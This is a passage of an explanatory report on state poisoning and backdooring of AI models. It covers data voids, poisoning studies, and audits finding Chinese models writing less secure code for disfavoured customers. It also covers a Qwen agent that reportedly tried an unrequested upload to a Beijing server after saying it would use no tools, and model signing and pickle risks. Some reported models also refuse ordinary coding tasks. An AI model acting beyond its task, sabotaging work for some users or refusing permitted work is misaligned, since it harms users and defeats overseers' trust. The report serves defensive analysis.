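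Most of the difference probably comes from the questions. In the tests by Alyukov and colleagues, almost all the Pravda citations came from very specific prompts on subjects that ordinary news outlets hadn't covered, which researchers call data voids. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a brief from the Global Disinformation Index, used only questions about such subjects. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated the contested claim in about 70% of their answers. Many of those answers included a warning, so a fairer measure is how often the models presented the claim as true, which works out to about a third of all answers for Mistral and a fifth for Claude.

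Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the main problem is gaps in coverage rather than manipulation. But a state can fill a gap on purpose, or create one by inventing an event that nobody else has covered. GDI gives the example of a claim, found only on Russian state-aligned sites, that Russia had captured a village called Volnoye.

These studies mostly apply to chatbots that search the web before they answer. They provide little evidence about a model's weights, because a chatbot can quote a Pravda article published yesterday that was never in its training data. A person who runs an open-weight model without web search would not have this problem.

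There is separate evidence that state media in training data changes a model's answers. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Nature, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues found that 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents in a widely used collection of training text matched media scripted or curated by the Chinese state. They then trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on more of this material. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. Across 37 countries, commercial models' answers in the local language tended to favour the government more where the press was less free, although this is only a correlation. The problem may be worst in languages with little text online, such as Uyghur, where *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) puts state media at 17.8% of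 web data.

Governments write most of this material for human readers, so models may learn a state's views without any attack. It also tilts answers for everyone and has no trigger. Planting a backdoor would require documents written for that purpose, and Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how many would get through if an attacker posted them as comments on ordinary websites. They did this without posting anything on real sites, by inserting text into saved pages and running it through a public set of data filters:

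*chance of inclusion = share of pages that take comments × share of comments the software extracts × share that pass the filters*

*= 3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5% ≈ 0.13%*

In the study by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents produced the gibberish backdoor. To get that many into the training data, an attacker would have to comment on roughly 190,000 pages, which automated software could do.

Getting text into a model's training data is easier than changing how the finished model behaves. Graf and colleagues trained small models on comments that favoured one brand over another, such as Citroën over Renault. With 0.1% of the training text poisoned, the largest model's preference for the favoured brand rose by 19 percentage points. After the model was trained for conversation, less than 3 points remained. Some developers also rewrite their data with another model. This rewriting removed gibberish triggers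 but kept about two-thirds of the false claims. Poisoning the open web therefore looks better suited to spreading opinions than to planting a precise backdoor.

Exposure has not stopped the Pravda network. Its German edition was still publishing about 100 articles a day in June 2026, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*. But exposure did give developers a list of sites to block. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a multilingual European model, reports that the model's developers removed the network from their training data along with other sites under EU sanctions.

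| Route | Access needed | Whom it can reach | Chance of exposure | Nearest real case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Power over the company | Every user, or a few chosen by the trigger | Low at first, but employees may talk and the weights stay public | Dual_EC_DRBG |
| Insider | One person with access to data or training | The same, if later training doesn't weaken the backdoor | Moderate, since colleagues may notice | xz Utils |
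| Tampered copy | The weights and a hub account | Whoever picks that copy | High once someone compares it with the original | Fake OpenAI release (malware only) |
| Open web | None | Users of any model trained on the text | High for mass propaganda, lower for a few hundred documents | Pravda network |

### Would a state think it worthwhile?

The argument that a state would poison a model has four premises:

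1. It can plant behaviour that stays hidden and works when needed.
2. It wants something that this behaviour would provide.
3. The people it is after will run the model where the behaviour can do damage.
4. The gain is worth the risk of discovery, and no easier method would do.

**Capability** is the easiest part of the threat to accept, at least for a state with a cooperative developer. The published experiments used fairly small models and modest budgets, and a state could keep trying until the backdoor worked. After release, however, customers retrain and compress their copies, and the state can't repair a backdoor that this breaks.

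A state that wants to spread its views doesn't need a trigger, since a model can give the official line on Taiwan to everyone who asks. Hidden behaviour makes more sense for stealing credentials or planting security holes in particular software, both of which states plainly want to do.

**A useful target** is harder to find. Defence ministries are unlikely to choose a rival's model knowingly, but they may get one through a supplier, as Cursor's customers got a model built on Kimi K2.5. A state that poisons the weights also doesn't learn who is running the model or what an agent has permission to do. If people use the developer's own app instead, the state may be able to read their messages, or have the company give one person a different model without leaving a public file. Poisoned weights are therefore mainly useful against people who avoid the app as a precaution.

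People disagree most about **the risk of discovery**. Anyone can keep a copy of published weights indefinitely, so a backdoor planted in 2026 could still be found with the detection methods of 2036. That should worry a cautious intelligence service. Others reply that a trigger can be so narrow that nobody outside the target ever sees it. The random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG gives some support to both sides. Outsiders spotted its weakness within about a year, but products went on using it for another six, and it took a leak to show what the NSA had probably done.

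Discovery could also badly damage a country's AI industry. Chinese developers have spent years winning users abroad, and one proven backdoor in Qwen might lose many of them in a week. *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, argues that the intelligence law alone has already led foreign governments and companies to scrutinise Chinese firms more closely. This risk to the industry is probably the strongest reason to doubt that Beijing would poison a flagship model. The reason is weaker if the intelligence service that gains from the backdoor isn't held responsible for the lost sales, and weaker still for a tampered copy or a poisoned foreign model, where the state's own companies are not the obvious suspects.

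A state might also hope to deny responsibility. A backdoor in a Chinese model could be the work of the government, a rogue employee, or a foreign intelligence service that wanted to discredit the company. It might even look like an accident, since models often write insecure code without being sabotaged. A security hole that appears slightly more often for one customer could pass as a flaw in training, but a model that uploads passwords whenever it sees a certain company's name could not.

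Finally, spies have easier methods, such as sending an employee a fake login page or exploiting a known flaw in a company's software, and they lose little if these fail. Poisoning a major model therefore looks like a poor choice for everyday espionage. It becomes more attractive when all other methods have failed against a target, or when a state wants to prepare an attack years ahead and use it once, in a crisis.

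### The United States and its allies

These premises all apply to other countries as well as China. The United States has the skill, the motive and a record of doing similar things. For decades the CIA, at first jointly with West German intelligence, secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged encryption machines to more than 100 governments. In early 2025, according to press reports, the British government secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted cloud backups, and Apple withdrew the encryption feature from British users.

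The legal systems still differ. Tanner points out that American companies have gone to federal court to fight demands for information and the secrecy orders attached to them, while the Chinese law has no procedure for suspending an improper demand. Courts, leakers and a free press make a secret programme riskier for Washington than for Beijing, although they did not prevent Dual_EC_DRBG.

American agencies may have less need to poison weights, because many foreigners use American models on American servers. But a user in Tehran or Shanghai might wonder whether an American open-weight model is poisoned, just as a user in Washington might wonder about Qwen. Beijing also worries about attacks on its own models. UDN's *陸開源AI拓展海外市場 北京憂「數據投毒」等風險* reports that participants at a recent cybersecurity conference in China discussed the danger that outsiders could feed Chinese chatbots manipulated data.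 Chinese officials' concerns included answers that undermine the official account of Xinjiang and Taiwan.

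## Has a state-poisoned model been found?

As of early December 2026, nobody has published evidence that a state deliberately put a backdoor into a released model. Several findings are suspicious, all of them about Chinese models. Three companies have reported that some of these models write less secure code when the customer is someone the Chinese government dislikes, and a fourth caught a Qwen model trying to send a file to a server in Beijing. None of the four has shown that anyone planted the behaviour.

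In November 2026 CERT-AGID, the computer security team of Italy's digital agency, trained a backdoor into Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model. Key4biz's *AI, i modelli open-weight cinesi possono diventare cavalli di Troia?* explains that in all six tests where a particular outside tool was available, the altered model made a web request that nobody had asked for. It never did so when the tool was missing or had another name. Because the team planted this behaviour itself, the experiment provides no evidence about the Qwen models that Alibaba publishes.

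### Telling a backdoor from other faults

Suppose a Chinese model writes an insecure login page for an American defence contractor. Somebody may have planted a backdoor that reacts to such contractors, or the model may simply write poor login pages for everyone. The flaw may also be a side effect of political training, because a model that has learned to treat certain groups as bad may do worse work for them even though nobody trained it to. Censorship, where the developer trains a model to avoid a topic or give the official line on it, is a less likely explanation because it normally produces a refusal rather than insecure code.

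The simplest test is to repeat the request many times and change only the customer. A model that is bad at security will make the same mistakes whoever the customer is. Such mistakes are common. In October 2026 the software security company Veracode reported vulnerabilities in 38% of the code it had collected from 18 models, according to TechRadar's *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks*. Even the two best models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol, failed 27% of the time.

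If the customer does make a difference, the size of that difference can help distinguish a backdoor from a side effect. A well-trained backdoor works almost every time its trigger appears and almost never otherwise. Pallakonda and colleagues planted a date trigger that behaved this way. A side effect is more likely to change a rate by a few percentage points and to appear with many related words, because the model has learned a loose association.

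It also helps to consider whether an attacker could use the damage. An attacker wants a dependable result, such as the same security hole every time or an upload to an address the attacker controls. Assorted mistakes are much less useful, and code that doesn't run is useless. Testers should also run the weights on their own machine, because a filter on the developer's servers can cause refusals that the downloaded file would not.

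| Explanation | When the behaviour appears | What it looks like | What would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | Almost always with the trigger, almost never without it | Hidden, and useful to an attacker | The poisoned training examples, a leak or a confession |
| Censorship | Across a whole forbidden topic | Open refusals or the official line | The developer's content rules |
| Side effect of political training | Somewhat more often on related topics | Assorted mistakes that help nobody in particular | The effect fades when someone removes the political training |
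| Poor quality | For every customer | Assorted mistakes | The same failure rate whoever is asking |

These tests can't prove intent, since a careful state could make a backdoor resemble a side effect. Behaviour alone would be convincing only if the trigger were so odd and specific that nobody could have taught it by accident.

### The Qwen model that tried to reach Beijing

The newest case comes from an October 2026 security test by Cohere, a Canadian AI company. Cohere asked Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. According to CNA's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test*, the model instead surveyed the computer it was on, then tried to upload a test file to Alibaba Cloud storage in Beijing. It had just written in its reasoning that it would not use any outside tools. The upload failed because Cohere's test machine had no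 internet connection.

The reported upload attempt is closer to the popular idea of a backdoor than anything in the studies of insecure code. According to The Vanguard USA's *Cohere says Alibaba Qwen3.8 tried a Beijing file upload*, Cohere said the behaviour could be a harmless remnant of training or a deliberate way of "calling home", and that nobody outside Alibaba could tell which.

Outside researchers who looked at the evidence mostly favoured the harmless explanation. Developers train agents in thousands of simulated computer environments and reward them for finishing tasks. IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server* explains that if Alibaba's environments routinely saved files to its own cloud, the model could have learned to save files there by default. Ivan Zhang, a co-founder of Cohere, said its models had also picked up strange habits in training.

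The details fit this explanation fairly well. The file contained placeholder text rather than anything secret, and nobody has found a trigger. But a thief might well send a harmless file first to test the connection. The server's address alone doesn't show who would have received the file, because Alibaba rents cloud storage to other customers.

Cohere then typed the start of a network command and let the model finish it. The model sometimes filled in the addresses of Alibaba servers. The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server* reports critics' objection that this steered the model towards the behaviour instead of measuring how often it happens unprompted. The test can't measure frequency, but it does show that the model had learned the addresses. Cohere maintains that the original attempt happened without such prompting. Cohere sells its own models to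 governments as an alternative to foreign ones, so it gains if they distrust Qwen, but it also published its raw records and a script so that others could check.

Cohere saw the behaviour in fewer than one in 100,000 actions. A service that handles 10 million actions a week could have up to 100 attempts a week. At a rate of one in 100,000, a company would have to watch about 300,000 actions to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

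Alibaba could clear up much of this by showing whether the address appears in its training environments. It had not commented when the first reports came out. Outsiders could search for an input that raises the rate from one in 100,000 to nearly 100%. Finding one would be strong evidence of a backdoor.

### DeepSeek's code for Tibet

The most cited study of insecure code is about DeepSeek-R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous in January 2025. In CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security company describes how it gave R1 50 programming tasks under 121 versions of the system prompt, the standing instruction that comes before a conversation. The plain version told the model that it was a helpful assistant that generates code. The others added a customer, a place or both, for example "for a cybersecurity company based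 in Taiwan". None of these additions had anything to do with the tasks. CrowdStrike sent every prompt five times:

*50 tasks × 121 versions × 5 repeats = 30,250 responses*

Another AI model graded the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A human graded 85 of the responses as a check, and the AI grader was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code. CrowdStrike ran the raw weights, so a filter on DeepSeek's servers can't explain the results.

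R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time with the plain prompt. When the prompt mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate of severe vulnerabilities was 27.2%. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, also made the code significantly less secure. In one example, R1 produced payment software for a bank in Tibet with secret values typed directly into the code, and wrote that the software followed PayPal's best practices. The program was not valid PHP, the language CrowdStrike had asked for.

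In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked R1 for a complete website for a Uyghur community group, using several of the sensitive phrases at once. R1 produced a working site that didn't check whether visitors had logged in, so anyone could open the administrator's page. CrowdStrike repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. A website for football fans also had flaws, but they were milder.

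CrowdStrike does not think that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", so DeepSeek probably trained the model to follow the party line. R1 may then have learned to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with bad things and written worse code when they appeared. Researchers call this kind of side effect emergent misalignment. The mistakes also look more like a side effect than a backdoor, because they varied and a program that doesn't run gives an attacker nothing to exploit.

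R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, often after planning a full answer in its reasoning. This is censorship rather than sabotage, because the user sees the refusal immediately, though CrowdStrike calls it an "intrinsic kill switch". CrowdStrike's test shows that at least some of the censorship is in the weights.

**The statistics** behind the Tibet figure are weaker than the headlines suggest. The increase is 8.2 percentage points, or 43% of the original rate, which CrowdStrike describes as "almost 50%". Each version of the prompt produced only 250 responses (50 tasks × 5 repeats). The standard error, which measures how much the gap between two groups would vary by chance, is then nearly 4 points:

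*√(0.19 × 0.81 ÷ 250 + 0.272 × 0.728 ÷ 250) ≈ 0.038*

The gap is about 2.2 times this, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about 3% of the time. That passes the usual 5% threshold, but not by much. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of 8.2 points, a study would need about 410 responses in each group:

*(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.19 × 0.81 + 0.272 × 0.728) ÷ 0.082² ≈ 410*

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold, and the 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detection. With 250 responses, the chance of detection is closer to 60%.

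A bigger problem is that CrowdStrike could compare 120 versions of the prompt with the plain one. Even if none had any effect, about six (120 × 0.05) would pass the 5% threshold by chance. CrowdStrike reports "several" significant results without saying how many or whether it corrected for this. The Tibet result also appears to be the largest it found, and the largest of many noisy results usually overstates the true effect.

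The overall pattern is harder to dismiss as chance than the Tibet figure. Chance false alarms would be spread across the whole list, which included American retailers and European carmakers, but CrowdStrike names Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, all subjects that Chinese censors care about. A better test would combine the responses to every prompt that mentions Tibet, which would give many more than 250, but CrowdStrike published a rate for only one of those prompts.

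Errors by the AI grader probably don't explain the gap. Random errors tend to hide a real difference rather than create one. Grading errors would create a gap only if the grader marked code more harshly when it mentioned Tibet, perhaps in a comment or a company name.

### A failed replication

A researcher on the forum LessWrong tried to reproduce the result with a colleague and couldn't. In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, the researcher, who posts as gersonkroiz, describes four attempts. Each compared two of CrowdStrike's triggers with a neutral control:

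- They gave R1 20 tasks, five times each, and had an AI model grade the code from 1 to 5, as CrowdStrike had done.
- They replaced the grades with yes-or-no questions about particular flaws.
- They gave R1 ordinary programming problems to see whether its work got worse in general.
- They used 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a test built by Meta and CrowdStrike that finds flaws with fixed rules instead of an AI grader.

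They noticed no difference in any of them. R1 began to refuse some of the programming problems only when they added that the company was affiliated with a "Falun Gong terrorist group".

This is fairly weak evidence against CrowdStrike's finding, because the samples were small. If CrowdStrike's two rates are correct, an experiment with 100 responses per group would detect the gap less than 30% of the time, and one with 282 would detect it about 64% of the time. The researchers also had no security background, and they warn that CrowdStrike left out many details of its design, so they may have found nothing because of their own approach.

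The replication also left little room for a trigger to make R1's code worse, because the code was vulnerable 85% of the time without one, compared with 19% in CrowdStrike's study. Commenters first suspected that the grader was too strict, but one who read R1's answers concluded that the code really was that insecure. The tasks may be part of the reason, since many seemed designed to have one obvious safe solution and one obvious unsafe one.

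The share of vulnerable code therefore depends heavily on the tasks and the grader. It was 19% in one study of R1 and 85% in another, so an 8-point difference between customers is small by comparison.

Evidence also conflicts on whether these habits spread to derivative models. CrowdStrike tested a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers (a process called distillation), and found the same biases, often stronger. But Semafor reports that when the AI company CTGT distilled a model from DeepSeek V4 Flash, the new model did not inherit its censorship. CTGT tested one pair of models on political questions and CrowdStrike tested code, so both findings may be right.

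### Booz Allen's test of five models

Booz Allen, a large American government contractor, extended this research to newer models. In May it tested four Chinese models and one American one for *What's in America's Code?*, published in June 2026. It asked the models to write, check and modify programs while varying who the customer seemed to be, then scored the code with automatic scanners and an AI reviewer.

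| Model | Change in vulnerability score for a US government customer | Refusals of US government tasks related to China |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder (Alibaba) | +130% | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 0% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | −18% | 2% |

The 130% figure in headlines applies to one model. DeepSeek's score hardly changed, and Kimi's didn't change at all. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* reports that Kimi had the lowest vulnerability score of the five models, lower than Claude's. This counts against Booz Allen's statement that Chinese models wrote less secure code in general.

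The technical appendix to Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* says the models did not generate backdoors, and the main report acknowledges that there is no proof anyone introduced the flaws intentionally. A Booz Allen researcher compared the models to a builder who leaves no secret gate in a castle wall but uses weaker mortar, in a webinar on the page for *There are major risks with allowing Chinese LLMs to code*.

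The same researcher offered a possible explanation. When the customer was a US federal agency, some models spent 70 to 150 lines of their reasoning on what Chinese policy allowed, even though the task was ordinary programming, and then wrote worse code. The worse code would then be a side effect of distraction. The figures partly fit this explanation, since the two models that refused most often also had the largest increases in vulnerabilities, but five models are too few to establish a pattern.

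When asked for air-defence software, MiniMax quoted a rule against helping with military work, then wrote the program anyway. The program referred to six software packages that did not exist. The rule covers military work in general and doesn't mention China.

**The design is weak because it includes only one American model.** Booz Allen therefore can't separate the effect of nationality from the effects of size, price or a particular company's habits. Even if nationality made no difference, the American model would have a one in five chance of getting the best result of the five.

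The sample is also much smaller than it first appears. The appendix counts 3,389 runs, but Booz Allen scored only 1,016 of them for vulnerabilities. If those were spread evenly over the five models and 27 descriptions of the customer, each combination would have only seven or eight programs, before any division by task or language. Booz Allen gives each change as a single figure with no range of uncertainty.

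Booz Allen's own refusal rates are too low to explain the missing 70%, which the appendix attributes to refusals. They average 35% across the five models even on the most sensitive tasks. Some of the unscored runs were probably audits or other tests that produced no new program to score.

Refusals can also distort the comparison. Suppose a model makes one mistake on each of ten simple tasks and three on each of ten complex tasks, for an average of two. If a mention of the US government makes it refuse eight of the simple tasks, the average for the remaining programs rises to 2.7, even though none of them got worse. The bias could also go the other way, if the model refuses the tasks it would have done worst. Comparing only the tasks that the model completed for both customers would avoid most of this problem.

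**The claim about refusals** is stronger than the data. Booz Allen paired requests about China with similar ones about Russia, such as a tool for detecting Chinese hackers and another for detecting Russian ones. This is a good way to test whether a model objects specifically to China-related work or to all work for the American military. In the appendix, Booz Allen states that every Chinese model accepted the Russian version and refused the Chinese version "in all cases", and that this held for "all five vendors", although only four of the five are Chinese. But its own chart shows that DeepSeek refused 8% of the China-related tasks and Kimi 32%.

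The appendix also says each prompt has two versions, but two of the 20 it lists have no Russian counterpart. One is for a messaging app for Uyghurs abroad. The other is for an app for Chinese whistleblowers and closely resembles the example Booz Allen prints with its chart.

Critics raised other objections. Fox News quotes Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, as saying that real government programmers would rarely tell a model whom they work for. Booz Allen replied in its webinar that people at start-ups often do. Lennart Heim, an independent AI researcher, found the study credible and noted that coding agents may learn the customer's name from the licence text at the top of a file. But he thought it "pretty implausible" that Chinese developers had planted these triggers on purpose, and expected the difference in security to be small in practice.

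Booz Allen also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells AI evaluation services, does technology work for the US government, and used the report to call for a ban on Chinese models in government and critical infrastructure. That doesn't make the measurements wrong, and Booz Allen published its prompts in more detail than many companies would. But nobody seems to have independently repeated the full study.

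Some accounts of the findings already leave out the qualifications. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs an incident monitor with an AI-written entry titled *Chinese AI Models Generate Vulnerable Code for US Users, Raising Security Concerns*. The entry classifies the findings as an incident that caused harm and lists Kimi among the models that write significantly more vulnerable code for the US government.

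### In the weights or on the server?

Booz Allen's report mentions both online and locally hosted models, but a representative told Fox News that the team had used the Chinese models online rather than downloading them. If so, the servers hosting the models could have added instructions or filters that someone running the same weights locally would not encounter.

There is good evidence that this can matter. Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, compared eight AI systems, including two copies of DeepSeek-R1. One ran on DeepSeek's own service and the other on Amazon's. They asked all eight 100 questions on subjects that are sensitive in China. An AI judge then scored how evasive or slanted each answer was, and they calculated:

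*deviation on a question = the system's score − the median score of the others*

They also used software that turns each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measured how far each system's answers were from the rest. With both methods, the R1 on DeepSeek's service differed clearly from the other systems, but the R1 on Amazon's service did not. Neither copy stood out on 100 questions about sensitive American subjects, so the difference was specific to questions about China.

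This is not limited to Chinese companies. Arbabi and Kerschbaum asked the same systems 50 questions about Meta, and Meta's own chatbot stood out from the others, although Llama 4, the open-weight model behind it, did not.

The audit suggests that much of R1's political slant came from DeepSeek's service, but CrowdStrike found strong signs of censorship in the raw weights. Both results could be correct, because CrowdStrike asked for code for a banned group while Arbabi and Kerschbaum asked political questions, and a model can treat these requests differently. Arbabi and Kerschbaum's method also measures only how far a system differs from its peers, most of which were Western. They accept that a different set of peers might give a different answer.

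For code, the best evidence that the problem is in the weights comes from Hirundo, an AI security company. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026) describes how Hirundo itself ran a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Coder and had it repeatedly build the same web service, changing only the customer. The service had to let users log in and store a secret. Hirundo then attacked the services with ready-made exploits, which is a better test than asking an AI model whether the code looks safe.

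Attacks succeeded against 70% of the services for an American defence contractor and 59% of those for a Chinese one, according to *ИИ-модель Alibaba создавала уязвимый код для США чаще, чем для Китая* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT. This is a relative increase of 19%, far below the 130% that Booz Allen reported for Qwen3-Coder, although Hirundo and Booz Allen measured different things. Even when Hirundo told the model to write secure code, the American contractor's services were 27% more likely to be hackable than a neutral customer's, though Hirundo built only 70 of them.

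Hirundo built 190 services for each contractor in the main test. If all of them count, chance would produce an 11-point gap about 2% of the time. That is reasonable evidence of an effect, but Hirundo compared several customers and two kinds of flaw, so it had several chances to find a gap this large. It also used only one programming task.

The gaps disappeared after Hirundo altered the weights to remove the model's political training. Luria takes this as proof that the political training caused them. The result supports the idea of a side effect, but almost any further training changes how a model writes code, so the political training may not have been the cause. Hirundo sells this treatment. Luria describes the CrowdStrike and Booz Allen studies as "early evidence of backdoors", but CrowdStrike thought deliberate sabotage unlikely, and Booz Allen said the models had not generated any backdoors.

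## What do checksums, signatures and file scans prove?

Users can't read billions of weights, but they can check some facts about a download. Software can show whether the files changed in transit, who approved them and whether they contain known kinds of malicious code. Other tests can show which model a file came from and, in rare cases, what data it was trained on. The weakest of these checks takes minutes, while the strongest can cost as much as training the model again.

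### Checksums

A checksum, or hash, is a short string that a program calculates from a file's contents. The most common method, SHA-256, always gives 64 characters, so a 13.9-gigabyte file of weights has a checksum as short as that of a single word. Changing one letter changes the whole result:

| Contents of the file | First 16 characters of the checksum |
|---|---|
| hello | 2cf24dba5fb0a30e |
| Hello | 185f8db32271fe25 |

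There are about 10⁷⁷ possible checksums, and nobody has published a practical way to build a second file that matches a given checksum. So if a download has the same checksum as the developer's file, the two files are identical.

As Tanveer points out, what a checksum shows about a file's origin depends on how the user knows that the checksum is genuine. Suppose a developer posts some weights on a model hub with the checksum 2cf2… beside them. A thief with the developer's password replaces the weights with a poisoned version and posts the new checksum, 185f…, instead. A user downloads the file, calculates 185f… and sees that it matches. The match shows only that the file arrived undamaged. It helps to get the checksum from somewhere the thief doesn't control, such as the developer's own website.

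Someone who broke into the hub could do the same to every model on it. This is a realistic worry because OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's production systems in July 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*.

Checksums are also little help with the compressed copies that many people download. Compression changes the file, so even a copy that nobody has tampered with has a different checksum from the original. A user could repeat the compression with the same tool and settings and compare the results, but would first have to download the full-size model.

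### Signatures

A signature shows who approved a file. The developer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Software uses the private key and the file's checksum to calculate the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the file, but only the holder of the private key can make a new signature. The thief in the example could replace the checksum but couldn't produce the developer's signature for the poisoned weights.

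A model consists of many files, and an attacker needs to change only one. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard for signing them all together. OpenSSF is an industry body for open-source software security. The signing tool lists every file and its checksum in a manifest, then signs the manifest. If someone later edits the tokenizer or the chat template, that file's checksum no longer matches the manifest and verification fails. The signature is a separate file, so the developer doesn't have to repackage the model.

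Private keys are a nuisance in practice, because developers lose them and thieves steal them. The standard allows several kinds of key, but Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends replacing long-lived keys with an ordinary login. Sigstore is a free signing service that many software projects already use. It works like this:

1. The signing tool calculates the checksums and writes the manifest.
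2. The developer logs in to an account with a provider such as Google or GitHub, which issues a token confirming who they are. An automated training system can have an identity of its own.
3. Sigstore checks the token and issues a certificate that ties this identity to a new key. The certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model.
4. The tool signs the manifest, and Sigstore enters the signature and certificate in a public log.
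5. The user's software recalculates the checksums, then checks the signature, the certificate and the log entry. The log shows that the signing took place while the certificate was valid, so this works years later.

To check a signature, the user has to tell the software which identity to expect. When Mithril Security uploaded its altered model as "EleuterAI", it could have signed the files under that name. The signature would have verified, and only a user who knew the correct spelling, "EleutherAI", would have noticed the difference.

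A rogue insider who can use the company's identity can still sign a model and release it under the company's name, and the company will find out only if somebody watches the public log. Sigstore presents the log as a way to prevent such releases, which is a little optimistic.

### How widely developers sign models

Nvidia has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, and says it is the first major model hub to do so. Signed models have a badge on their page, and a user can check one by downloading Nvidia's certificate and running a short command. One of Nvidia's examples is a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. The signature confirms that Nvidia published those files, but it is not evidence of what Meta did when it trained the model.

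OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a more automatic approach that Google tried on Kaggle, the hub it owns. In the experiment, Kaggle signed each model during upload, using the uploader's Kaggle identity. Developers would have nothing new to learn, which probably matters more for adoption than any technical detail. But anyone who took over a developer's account would also get a valid signature, because Kaggle identifies the uploader by the account. Signing at the end of training, before the files reach a hub, avoids this problem.

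Hugging Face is well behind on model signing. In July 2026 its documentation menu listed signed commits (a commit is one recorded change to a repository) and several malware scanners, but had no entry for model signatures. Developers can still upload a signature file along with their weights, though few users would know to look for it. In May 2026 the package page for Sigstore's signing tool, *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), still classed it as alpha, or early test software.

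This may change, because Nvidia, which signs its own models, agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face, the largest hub, for about $12.9 billion (Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). Even then, much of what people download would not carry the original developer's signature. If someone else had compressed the model, the user could at best get that person's signature.

### A genuine signature on a poisoned model

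A signature verifies even if the developer poisoned the model before signing it, a government ordered the poisoning, or an employee altered the training data and nobody noticed before release. Google (2025) says that signing lets users trust a model on the assumption that the infrastructure that trained it is trustworthy and uncompromised. People who worry about Chinese models doubt that assumption.

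Signatures make a poisoned model harder to disown. If researchers found a backdoor in an unsigned copy of Qwen, Alibaba could say that somebody had tampered with it. If Alibaba had signed the files and recorded them in a public log, the company would have to blame an employee, a stolen login or poisoned data from outside. A state that wanted to deny responsibility would also lose one of its better excuses.

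### Why opening a file can run code

A file in pickle, the older format for weights, contains a list of instructions that a small interpreter inside Python follows one at a time. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that these instructions can import and call nearly any function available to Python. A harmless file calls functions that reassemble the model, but a malicious one can run commands on the user's computer while the file is loading, before the model produces any output.

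Safetensors prevents this by storing only the weights and their labels. Its loader also rejects a file if the weights listed at the start don't exactly fill the rest of the file, so there is no room for extra data. Independent security auditors have reviewed the format.

PyTorch, the main software library for building neural networks, has a restricted loader for people who still need pickle. It permits a short list of functions and blocks all others. The restriction has been on by default since version 2.6. It also blocks harmless models that use unlisted functions. In a sample of 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle, Kellas and colleagues found 219 that the restricted loader couldn't load. Users had downloaded those repositories 79.6 million times in a month. Some libraries turn the restriction off so that their models work.

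Kellas and colleagues built a more flexible loader that analyzes each library's code to identify which functions its models need. It blocked all 84 malicious models in their tests but still failed to load about a fifth of the harmless ones.

Pickle is becoming less common among new models. In March 2025, 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads contained a pickle file. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found pickle in 9.3% of 10,023 similarly popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The two surveys used different methods to identify pickle files, but that is unlikely to explain such a large drop. However, old repositories stay online, and some of the new pickle files come from OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM.

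A repository can be unsafe even if its weights are safe. Siddiq and colleagues found custom loading code in 36,697 of 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. Loading software is supposed to run this code only with the user's permission. In July 2026 the security company Zafran described flaws in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image generators, that let a repository's code run without that permission. Hugging Face had fixed the flaws in May, but people download the library about seven million times a month, and many keep old versions. Zafran also reported a similar flaw in the Transformers library.

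### What the hub's scanners find

Hugging Face runs every file through ClamAV, a general antivirus program, whenever someone uploads a change, according to its *Malware Scanning*. The site warns visitors if any file looks unsafe. A second scanner, PickleScan, lists the functions that each pickle file imports and marks the suspicious ones. Two security companies, JFrog and Protect AI, add their own results. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* explains that code inside a model file is often harmless, so JFrog's scanner analyses what the code would do.

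The scanners sometimes give different results. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* says that Hugging Face may mark a model as dangerous when JFrog's product does not, and vice versa.

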